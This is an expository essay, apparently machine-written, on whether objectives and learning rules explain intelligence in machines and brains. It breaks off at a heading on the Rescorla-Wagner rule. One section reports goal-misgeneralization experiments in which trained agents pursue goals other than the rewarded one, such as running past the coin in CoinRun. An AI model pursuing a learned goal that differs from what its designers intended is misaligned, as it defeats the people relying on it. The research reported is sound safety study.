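# Do objectives and learning rules explain intelligence? Machine learning's account tested against neuroscience

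## What it means to explain intelligence by an objective and a learning rule

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems that improve at a task through experience, whereas older programs followed instructions that someone had written out in full. Its main tool is the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers almost always use a procedure to adjust the weights rather than picking them by hand. They choose the procedure and a measure of success, run the network on many examples, and keep the resulting weights. Networks trained this way recognise objects in photographs and beat the best human players at the board game Go.

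Neuroscientists have mostly explained brains by identifying which cells respond to what, which cells connect to which, and which chemicals pass between them. Some researchers now argue that the most useful things to know about a brain area are what its learning improves (its objective) and by what procedure (its learning rule), and that the adult wiring is largely the outcome of that process. Critics reply that one can describe almost anything as improving some quantity once one knows how it behaves, and that an explanation of a brain has to show how its parts produce the behaviour. Which side is right may well depend on the part of the brain.

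### Objective, learning rule and architecture

Engineers define a machine-learning system before training by choosing an objective function, a learning rule and an architecture. The objective function is the quantity that learning should raise or lower. Engineers call it a loss or a cost when learning should lower it, as with the share of photographs that a network mislabels. A game-playing program may instead learn to raise its reward, a signal that scores how good an outcome is. The learning rule is the procedure that changes connection strengths in response to experience. The architecture is the layout of units and connections before learning starts, which in an animal includes everything innate.

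Experience is also part of the explanation. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) observes that the papers on the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo describe the architecture, loss and learning rule in small equations and recipes, but can only refer to the data. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness with neural networks, counts training data as a fourth dimension of design. The distinction matters for animals because two brains with the same objective and innate layout will still differ if they grew up in different surroundings.

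A single unit with one input and one weight can show how an objective and a learning rule work together. Its output is the weight w times the input x. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The correct output, called the target t, is 3, so the unit's output is 2 too low. The loss is half the square of the error, L = ½(wx − t)², which here is ½ × 2² = 2.

The learning rule uses the gradient to set the direction in which it moves the weight. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the objective function fastest. With only one weight, it is an ordinary slope, here (wx − t)x = −2 × 2 = −4. The minus sign means a larger weight would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent, the standard family of learning rules in the field, takes a small step against the gradient. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, writes the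 step as θ ← θ − αg, where θ stands for the weights, g for an estimate of the gradient and α for the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The prediction rises to 1.8 and the loss falls from 2 to ½ × 1.2² = 0.72. A second step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26, and later steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the prediction is right and the loss is zero.

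One can change any one of the components without changing the others. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, describe a much cruder learning rule called "twiddle", which nudges one weight, checks whether the loss fell, and uses the result to choose which way to move the weight. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.96, so twiddle keeps raising it and also ends near 1.5, without computing a gradient. If the target is 4 instead of 3, both rules move the weight towards 2. The architecture limits what either rule can achieve. A unit that can only multiply its input by one number cannot output 3 for both an input of 2 and an input of 4, whatever the objective and however long it trains.

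In a model with one weight, it is clear what caused an error. In a network with many layers, any of millions of weights may have contributed to an error at the output, and working out how much each one contributed is called the credit assignment problem. Twiddling the weights one at a time is inefficient because each weight needs its own trial. Engineers instead use backpropagation, which computes the gradient for all the weights together. Researchers dispute whether the cortex does anything comparable.

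### The hypothesis about brains

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording applied this scheme to biology in three hypotheses. The first is that brains optimise cost functions, meaning that the cells of a brain area can change their properties, especially their synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another), to get better at the role the cost function defines. The second is that these cost functions differ between areas and change with age. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes take in, and an infant might learn simple visual contrasts before faces. The third is that the optimisation happens within structures that already suit the problem. For instance, some areas have dense loops of connections that suit them to short-term memory, and others seem to route information between regions.

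The proposal gives innate structure a large role. Marblestone and colleagues doubt that even a powerful general-purpose learning procedure would learn what an animal needs in the order it needs it. They suppose that evolution instead supplies a sequence of objectives. A developing duck, for example, imprints on its parent by storing a template of it, which then generates goals that help the duck acquire other skills, such as foraging. A face area in the brain might likewise start with a crude innate detector for two dots above a line, then make finer distinctions with the help of signals from other regions. In this account, genes shape the objectives as well as the architecture, so evidence of innate structure does not always count against the hypothesis.

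People discussing this programme tend to conflate three claims. The first, about engineering, is that one can build intelligence by choosing an objective, a learning rule and an architecture. Trained machines are good evidence for this, though how far a single objective can go is contested, and the boldest version of the claim is that reward is enough. The second, about biology, is that brains contain signals that act as an objective, meaning chemical or electrical activity that carries a score or an error to the synapses that change. Success in engineering cannot establish this, because a machine and an animal may do the same thing in different ways, so the evidence has to come from recordings and interventions in animals. The third, about explanation, is that the objective explains more about why a brain is as it is than the circuit does.

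Either the biological claim or the explanatory claim could be true without the other. An animal could have a working error signal that only slightly adjusts its behaviour, while innate wiring explains nearly everything of interest. An objective could also explain a circuit without any signal in the animal representing that objective, if natural selection shaped the circuit to meet it and left the individual nothing to learn. Much of the evidence offered for one claim is relevant only to the other.

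### What neuroscience offers instead, and when the accounts compete

The established alternative is to explain by mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) summarises the philosopher Carl Craver's view that an explanatory model identifies the entities, activities and organisation that produce a phenomenon. The classic success is the account of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began a line of experiments showing that many V1 cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Later researchers found that a short equation, the Gabor wavelet, captures much of this behaviour. It describes a small patch of light and dark stripes with a given position, spacing and tilt. With the equation, a researcher can tell what would happen if cells for one orientation were missing, without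 running a simulation.

Innate structure and development also help explain how the mechanism came about. Genes lay down cell types and large-scale connections, and some circuits may need very little from experience. Other circuits organise themselves without a teacher or reward. For example, Hebbian plasticity, a lasting change in connection strength that depends on whether two cells are active together, can give rise to ocular dominance columns, the stripes of visual cortex in which cells favour one eye. Marblestone and colleagues note that one can often view even this local self-organisation as optimising an objective. Certain Hebbian rules extract the principal components of the input, the few directions along which it varies most, and so reduce the error in reconstructing it.

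David Marr, a vision scientist, sorted accounts of information-processing systems into three levels in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that carry out the computation, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts. For the unit in the example, the computational account is that it should match its target. The algorithmic account describes the multiplication and the step against the gradient, and the implementational account would describe a location in a computer's memory or, in an animal, the receptors at a synapse.

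Accounts at different levels often answer different questions and so do not conflict. The Gabor equation describes how V1 cells respond. Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an explanation of why they respond that way. They trained a one-layer network to transmit its input accurately while keeping its total activity low, and it developed filters resembling Gabor wavelets that nobody had built in. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, make the same distinction for models of synaptic change. A phenomenological model summarises the data, for example with a curve relating the change in a synapse to the timing of two cells' impulses. A mechanistic model traces the causes of the change through membrane voltage, ion channels and calcium. They call a model normative if it starts from a function that the change should serve and the modeller then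 tries to show that real synapses come close to serving it.

Two accounts compete when they explain the same fact. If edge-tuned cells get their tuning by learning under some objective, an animal raised without normal visual input should lack the tuning or have a different form of it, whereas if genes determine the tuning, the deprivation should matter much less. Accounts at different levels also compete when the algorithm needs something that the implementation cannot supply. Synapses can respond only to chemical and electrical signals that reach them, a constraint that Bredenberg and Savin call locality. If a learning rule requires a particular cell to receive an error signal from a distant area, anatomists can refute it by showing that the necessary wiring doesn't exist.

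Philosophers disagree about how independent the top level is from mechanism. Chirimuuta (2014) recounts in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that David Kaplan extended Craver's mechanistic view to computational neuroscience to replace accounts that treated computational analysis as autonomous from mechanistic detail. Chirimuuta argues that computational explanation is distinct from mechanistic explanation. If Kaplan is right, an objective without a mechanism is at best a promising start to an explanation.

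### The danger of triviality

An optimisation principle alone cannot explain what is special about the brain, because such principles also describe things that do not learn. Physicists can derive the path of a thrown stone, for example, by finding the path that minimises a quantity called action. In *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, Werbos recalls proposing an optimisation model of intelligence to a well-known neuroscientist in 1971–72. The neuroscientist objected that the universe also maximises a kind of utility function, yet physicists do not describe it in human terms. Werbos took the remark as support, asking why a principle that works in physics should not also work in neuroscience. His reply may justify describing the brain as an optimiser, but it does not explain how a brain differs from a stone.

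Marblestone and colleagues recognise this difficulty and note that evolution, too, can be viewed as optimisation. They respond with a stronger claim, that the brain has powerful mechanisms for credit assignment, which let it adjust individual cells in many-layered networks to improve a global result, and mechanisms for specifying which cost functions its networks work on. A stone has neither kind of mechanism, and it could turn out that brains lack one or both.

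Bredenberg and Savin point out that if a theorist declares that a neural system's objective is to behave exactly as it does, the objective fits every observation and predicts none. A good objective has to be simple and still account for many phenomena. But an objective can also be too simple. Early theories showed how synapses in a sensory system could carry out principal component analysis, which captures only the means and covariances of the input, whereas cells in the visual cortex also respond selectively to textures and classes of object.

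What would it take to show that a plasticity rule, the biological version of a learning rule, lowers a particular loss? Bredenberg and Savin give a precise condition. Write W for all the weights, ΔW for the change that the rule makes, and L for the loss. When the change is small, the new loss is approximately the old loss plus the inner product of the gradient with the change:

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + (dL/dW)ᵀ ΔW

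The inner product of the gradient and the weight change is the sum of each weight's gradient times that weight's change. The loss falls if this sum is negative, or (dL/dW)ᵀ ΔW < 0. Exact gradient descent meets this condition, and so do many less exact rules.

Suppose the unit from the example gains a second input of 1, whose weight starts at 0. The prediction is still 1, and the gradient is −4 for the first weight and −2 for the second. An imprecise rule raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.05, which is the wrong direction for the second. The inner product is −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, and the loss falls by roughly that much, from 2 to 1.71. This tolerance matters for biology because no synapse is likely to have access to an exact gradient. Some proposed rules are noisy estimates of the gradient and meet the condition on average, but not at every step. Others are systematically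 biased but still meet it under reasonable assumptions.

A negative inner product guarantees that the loss will fall only if the change is small enough. In the original unit with one weight, a learning rate of 0.6 would move the weight from 0.5 to 2.9. The inner product is still negative, but the prediction overshoots to 5.8 and the loss rises from 2 to 3.92.

Meeting the condition does not single out an objective, because an update that lowers one loss also lowers infinitely many similar ones. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that the choice among them "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system." The final state does not identify the objective either. Suppose an observer finds the one-weight unit after training, with its weight at 1.5. Half the squared error and the fourth power of the error both have their minimum there, and so does an objective with no outside target, such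 as holding the unit's activity steady at 3. If the observer moved the target to 4 and the weight followed, that would rule out the steady-activity objective. But squared error and the fourth power of the error would still lead to the same weight for every target.

Real synapses present the same puzzle. Some synaptic changes seem to keep excitation and inhibition in balance, and one theory treats that balance as the objective. In a later theory, the cells learn to predict their sensory input, and the balance is a by-product. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, suggest a more disciplined way to choose an objective. They assume that each neuron's responses help to drive the network towards rewarded states, and they infer those states from the recorded responses. The inferred reward function predicts how the network should adapt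 when its surroundings or its own structure change, so the objective can be tested against data that were not used to infer it.

In some cases, learning is plainly useful but poorly described by an objective. Bredenberg and Savin's example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory that learns by a Hebbian rule. After the network has stored several patterns, a fragment of one sets off activity that settles into the whole pattern. The stored patterns are attractors, states towards which nearby states of activity move. The rule is valuable because it creates these attractors, not because it directly minimises an objective. Activity in the network does lower a quantity called energy, but this happens during recall, when the weights stay fixed. One could invent a loss afterwards and show that the Hebbian rule lowers it, but the attractors would still be the more informative description.

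Survival and reproduction, which seem the natural objectives for an animal, also pose a difficulty. Bengio points out that what promotes them keeps changing, because it depends on the behaviour of other animals, which also learn and evolve. His own hypothesis is more modest. He proposes that when a single brain learns, it approximately optimises some objective internal to it.

### Explanation or redescription

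Lillicrap and Kording argue for objectives and learning rules from the experience of people who build networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is stored in millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They attribute this difference to how far a description can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No such short set of rules is known for playing Go well. Other researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which are no easier to interpret than millions. Most of what such a system contains comes from the world, which is full of facts that have no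 short summary. Lillicrap and Kording's example is everything an adult knows about balloons.

The human genome holds less information, at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it redundant, and only some of its roughly 20,000 genes concern the brain. Lillicrap and Kording therefore conjecture that a brain's rules for development and learning are far easier to understand than the connections they produce. They recommend asking how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

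The argument depends on trained networks remaining opaque. Since 2019, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tried to recover the computations inside them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little consensus on a framework, so the premise is weaker than it was but still holds. The argument also assumes that most of what we want explained is learned. That is reasonable for knowledge about balloons, but much less so for the reflex that keeps the gaze steady when the head turns, which Lillicrap and Kording themselves cite as a domain simple enough to model well. They also count anatomy and development among the things with short descriptions, so their argument supports studying how brains come about, including innate structure as much as objectives.

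In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021, published in a journal in two parts in 2024), Cao and Yamins defend the explanatory claim. They argue that we understand a system when we know what its behaviour depends on, and that in biology some of those dependencies run from what an animal has to do to the mechanism that does it. They imagine a landscape in which each point is one setting of a network's weights and its height is how well the network performs. If the landscape has a single peak, any system that does the task well must resemble the one at the top, so knowing the task explains the mechanism. If there are many scattered peaks, the mechanism we find is mostly an accident of history. According to their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions.

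That was an informal idea until Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of it for artificial networks in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer that must behave nonlinearly (respond with more than a weighted sum of their inputs) for the network to solve it. Suppose two networks solve the task and their activity matches, up to a linear transformation, at two neighbouring layers. Then at least a fraction m/d of the d units in the earlier layer must match one for one. If the task requires 80 of 100 units to be nonlinear, for example, at least 80 must match. A second set of theorems shows that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, a match at the last layer implies a match at all earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi infer that convergence between brains and trained networks is probably inevitable. But the theorems cover networks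 of similar layered design with no units to spare, and whether a cortex is minimal in that sense is an open empirical question.

Contravariance limits how many mechanisms can meet a given objective, but not how many objectives a given mechanism could be meeting, which is the ambiguity Bredenberg and Savin describe. A close match between a brain and a trained network shows that the training task was demanding enough to produce such a mechanism, but some other task might have produced it too.

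Critics doubt that such models explain at all. Craver contrasts explanatory models with phenomenal ones, which describe and predict a phenomenon without showing the mechanism behind it. Craver and Kaplan turned this contrast into a requirement that the parts of a model map onto the parts of its target. By that standard, an objective alone only redescribes the phenomenon, because it has no parts to map. Cao and Yamins reply with a looser requirement, which, as *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* reports, allows abstraction and does not require the model's internal structure to be identical to the brain's. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues instead that there is a trade-off between a model's predictive accuracy and the understanding it gives the scientist. Cao and Yamins partly agree. They accept that a deep network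 describes V1 more accurately than the Gabor equation but is much harder to understand, and they think the answer to the "why" question justifies that difficulty.

The objection that an objective only redescribes behaviour is strongest when a theorist has inferred the objective from finished behaviour. It has little force when researchers can identify the objective in the brain, alter it and predict the result. Whether they can do this varies between brain systems and depends on the answers to three questions. Does the animal have a physical signal that rises and falls with the supposed reward or error and reaches the synapses that change? Does changing that signal change what the animal learns in the way the learning rule implies? Does knowing the objective let researchers predict anything they could not have predicted from the animal's wiring, innate structure or experience?

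## Machines trained on a simple objective

An engineer writes down a trained machine's objective, so nobody has to infer it. That makes machines the best evidence for the engineering claim. It also lets researchers check how much of the result the objective explains and how much comes from the rest of the system and its data.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, described in a 2017 preprint and in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough*, 2021). According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. *Reinforcement Learning and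 Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it needed about 20 million games of chess to reach superhuman play and about 44 million to beat Stockfish, the best conventional chess program of the time.

A win at the end of a long game gives no hint of which moves deserve the credit. AlphaZero handles this credit assignment problem with a network and a search. For any position, the network outputs v, an estimate of the final result between −1 and +1, and p, a probability for each legal move. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then tries out many lines of play from the position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and uses v to judge the positions it reaches. The moves it explores most are usually better than the ones the network would have picked alone. After the game, the network learns from both the search and the result, by lowering this loss:

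L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the result for the player to move, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. The full loss has a third term, which keeps the weights small. Suppose the player went on to win, so z = 1, but the network had estimated v = 0.2. The first term is 0.8² = 0.64. If the network gave two legal moves a probability of 0.5 each, and 70% of the search went to the first and the rest to the second, the second term is 0.69. Gradient descent raises v and shifts probability towards the first move. The next search then starts from a better network and produces better targets for training it.

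Only the first term uses the result of the game directly. For the second, the search supplies a detailed target for every position. The search can do this because the rules let the program work out the exact position after any move and recognise when a game is over. An animal has no exact simulator of its surroundings and cannot practise escaping a predator 20 million times.

The engineers also chose a network design that suited Go, and the 2017 preprint acknowledges that it is arguably less suited to chess and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same design learned all three games, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The learning procedure carried over between games, but the knowledge in the weights was specific to each one. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that the compact, general part of such a system is the recipe that produces it.

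### Predicting the next word

Language models start from a different objective. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training lowers the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and wₜ is the token at position t. In a simplified example with only three possible continuations, a model given the words "the cat sat on the" assigns a probability of 0.25 to "mat", 0.60 to "floor" and 0.15 to "moon". The text continues with "mat", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If the model had given "mat" a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been 4.61.

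The network computes these probabilities from a raw score for each word. The gradient for each score is the word's probability, with 1 subtracted for the word that occurred, which gives −0.75 for "mat", 0.60 for "floor" and 0.15 for "moon". One step against this gradient with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of "mat" to 0.54 and lowers the loss to 0.62. Engineers cannot adjust the scores directly, so they use backpropagation to calculate how to change the weights that produced them.

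No one has to label the text, because each next word serves as the answer. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its input from other parts. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of openly published models that are small by current standards, through training. For the version with 160 million weights, the average loss on new text fell from about 11 to about 3.9, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 50 tokens. Over the same period, its score on a grammar test rose from chance level (48%) to 74%, and a version with 410 million weights reached 81%. The loss contains no term for grammar, but the models learned some because it helps to predict words.

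Prediction alone teaches a model to continue any document, including false and useless ones, so developers usually add reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a question. People, another model or an automatic check (such as running a piece of code) score them. A common form of learning rule then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ ln p(answer)

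where R is the score of an answer, b is the average score and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. If two answers score 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so the rule makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe a small example. A student model completes a story, a larger model scores the completion for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learns from the scores.

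Training a chatbot therefore involves at least two objectives, applied one after the other, so next-word prediction alone cannot explain everything the finished chatbot does. Marblestone and colleagues propose that the brain likewise uses different objectives at different stages.

### Is reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, then at DeepMind, made the boldest version of the engineering claim in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. They claim that, in a rich enough environment, a wide range of abilities will arise from a single reward that was not designed to produce them. They set aside the trivial version, in which almost any behaviour can be induced by designing a reward for it, for example by rewarding an agent whenever it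 produces a grammatical sentence.

One of Silver and colleagues' examples is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. An agent with a much odder reward, +1 for every round pebble it collects, would benefit from understanding tides, making tools, persuading people to help and eventually founding a pebble-collecting company. Silver and colleagues infer that intelligence may be quite insensitive to the choice of reward. They also think a single reward explains abilities better than a separate objective for each would, because it gives a reason for each ability to exist. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because it would otherwise risk being eaten.

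"Reward is enough" also conjectures that agents that learn by trial and error will, in practice, acquire these abilities if they are powerful enough and their environment is complex enough. The paper's first claim is close to true by definition, since an agent that perceives badly is not maximising its reward if perceiving well would bring more. The conjecture is empirical, and the main evidence for it is AlphaZero, which learned from wins and losses alone to balance influence against territory in Go and to use the mobility of its pieces in chess. But a board game is a much simpler environment than a forest, and the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience such learning would take.

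*Reward is enough* argues that prediction does not tell an agent which action to choose, and that imitation may confine it to what people have already done. Language models have made a lot of progress since 2021 by learning from human text, which might seem to count against the thesis. Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) accepts that progress but develops the earlier argument, making the case for reward as the way to go further. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which announces a talk by Sutton, summarises the paper as describing a shift from learning solely from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions and observations. Silver and Sutton want the rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and not from a person's advance opinion of an answer.

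Critics have attacked the idea that a reward can be a single number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) argue for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* and, with further colleagues, in the journal article *Scalar reward is not enough*. Suppose an animal can go to a site with 10 units of food only, a site with 10 units of water only, or a site with 4 units of each. If its reward is a weighted sum of food and water, with fixed weights that add up to 1, the mixed site always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will send the animal to the only site where it can both eat and drink.

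The reply is that a single number need not be a weighted sum. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the mixed site scores 4 and the others score 0. Silver and colleagues note that a scalar reward can also express trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. The critics' better argument is about changing needs. An animal that learned one overall value for each site while hungry has little basis for choosing between sites when it becomes thirsty, whereas an animal that stored food and water separately can reweigh them at once. The first animal could be given its own thirst as an extra input, but it would then have to learn the values again while thirsty. The objection therefore gives a good reason why a brain might keep several numbers, though it does not show that a single number is insufficient in principle.

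*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. For example, a task might involve two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and require using the same side in both. "Always left" and "always right" should both be optimal. But if they are, left and right must be equally good in each room, so going left in one room and right in the other is also optimal, which the task forbids.

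Letting the agent remember which door it used last removes the problem, because the reward can then depend on that memory. Silver and colleagues define the environment so that its outputs, including the reward, can depend on the whole history of interaction. They also distinguish their thesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can express all goals. Abel and colleagues' result limits the older hypothesis when rewards are Markov, but it counts less against the claim that pursuing some suitable reward would produce intelligence. Singh and Precup co-wrote both papers.

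For the study of brains, the more serious objection is that the claim that reward is enough explains very little about how any animal acquired its abilities. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat it without offering specific evidence. His criticism is too harsh on the AlphaZero results, but the complaint about vagueness has some force. Silver and colleagues discuss a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They accept that its knowledge of predators may be innate, and they treat reproductive success as a reward that evolution maximised. On this account, reward explains the escape whether the gazelle inherited the ability or learned it, so the thesis doesn't help a neuroscientist who wants to know which happened.

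### Same objective, different goals

Even when engineers know the objective exactly, they may not know what a system has learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agents were rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but tended to run past the coin to the end of the level, even though reaching the end had never itself been rewarded.

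This can happen because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every training level. Two objectives that agree on every training example also give the same gradient at every step, so gradient descent can't distinguish between them. Which one the agent learns depends on something else, such as the architecture, the starting weights, or which feature of the scene is easier to detect. More varied experience helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to collect it.

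Later experiments found the same problem elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that already did so. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of a network trained with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels (groups of units that respond to the same feature in different places) that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the agent to other places by altering the activity in these channels. They also found that the network pursued more than one goal, depending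 on the layout of the maze.

The difference between a training reward and a learned goal matters for the search for objectives in brains, because the two have different physical bases. In the maze network, the reward came from outside and had no further role once training ended, while the goal was a pattern of activity that continued to direct behaviour. A neuroscientist who found an animal's reward signal would know what had strengthened its behaviour. To predict what the animal would do in a new place, they would also need to know what it had experienced and how its brain tends to generalise.

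### How much language a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than models are trained on. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses transcripts from 42 children to estimate that adults direct about 1,537 words an hour at a child. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or some 34 million by the fifth birthday. A child one standard deviation below the average would have heard about 20 million words by then, and a child one standard deviation above it about 58 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) quotes three other estimates for the same age, which together span 6 million to 60 million words.

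*Reading Without a Reader* puts a child's exposure at about 100 million words by the age of 13. Pythia's training text contained about 230 billion words, or 2,300 times as many. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), current models typically train on trillions of words. One trillion words is about 30,000 times what the average five-year-old has heard.

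*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing the number of words people and language models receive may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich context and language models receive only raw text. A child who hears "cup" may also see the cup, reach for it and see someone else look at it.

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues report the best results for a model called GPT-BERT, which scores 81% after training on 10 million words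 and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled judgements reach 96%. Models can therefore approach human accuracy with this amount of text, although they usually read it several times.

Progress has since been slow. The 2025 competition limited entrants to about ten passes through their text, and no new entry in the 100-million-word text category beat GPT-BERT, which had won the year before. Many teams tried arranging the text from easy to hard, as a child might meet it, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the architecture or the training objective helped most. Other ways of making training more like childhood have not helped much either. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no model trained by interacting with a teacher model outperformed those trained on text alone. It also reports that no entry trained on images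 and text beat the organisers' baselines, though the image data the organisers supplied may have held those entries back. The 2026 competition has added a multilingual category covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score posted by 6 May on a test of this kind in any of the three languages was 80.75%, on English BLiMP in the 100-million-word category. Its own French model reached 85.97% on a similar test in Quebec French.

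Models do much worse on the constructions at the centre of the debate about innate grammar. In what linguists call the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because the speech they hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet they all arrive at essentially the same one. Some researchers think language models refute this argument, because they learn grammar without built-in constraints specific to language. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models have not done so on a child's amount of data. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of the rare constructions that the argument relies on, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words barely beat chance at forming questions. Children handle syntax much as adults do by about the age of five. Bazin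 and colleagues add that these failures do not prove Chomsky right.

Children and models also respond differently to the language they receive. The same amount of new speech teaches an older child more words than a younger one, but *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* finds no such acceleration in the models. Bazin and colleagues note that models trained on 4.3 million words score the same on BLiMP whether the words come from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They infer from this that children and models learn by different computations. That inference is less secure because researchers still disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. The type of text can also matter to a model. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the speech that individual children heard, concludes that the composition of the input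 matters as well as the quantity.

The gap rules out one simple account, in which a child is a standard language model that learns by predicting the words it hears. Brains could still have an objective, and could even predict words. Wilcox (2025) and fellow organisers of BabyLM conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible mechanisms. The gap could be due to the sights and actions that accompany speech, an innate layout that suits language, a more efficient learning rule or a different objective. Adam Marblestone, interviewed by Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, suspects the objective, particularly the many specialised cost functions that evolution may have built into the brain. A child differs from a language model in all of these ways at once, so we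 cannot work out which of them matters by comparing word counts.

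## Dopamine cells and the reward prediction error

Engineers give a trained machine both its reward and the rule that uses it, but researchers studying an animal have to find them. The best-supported candidate is a group of midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning, motivation and movement. Many of these cells appear to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before. The idea came from the psychology of animal learning. Computer scientists then developed it into an algorithm, which was later found to match recordings from monkeys.

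### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

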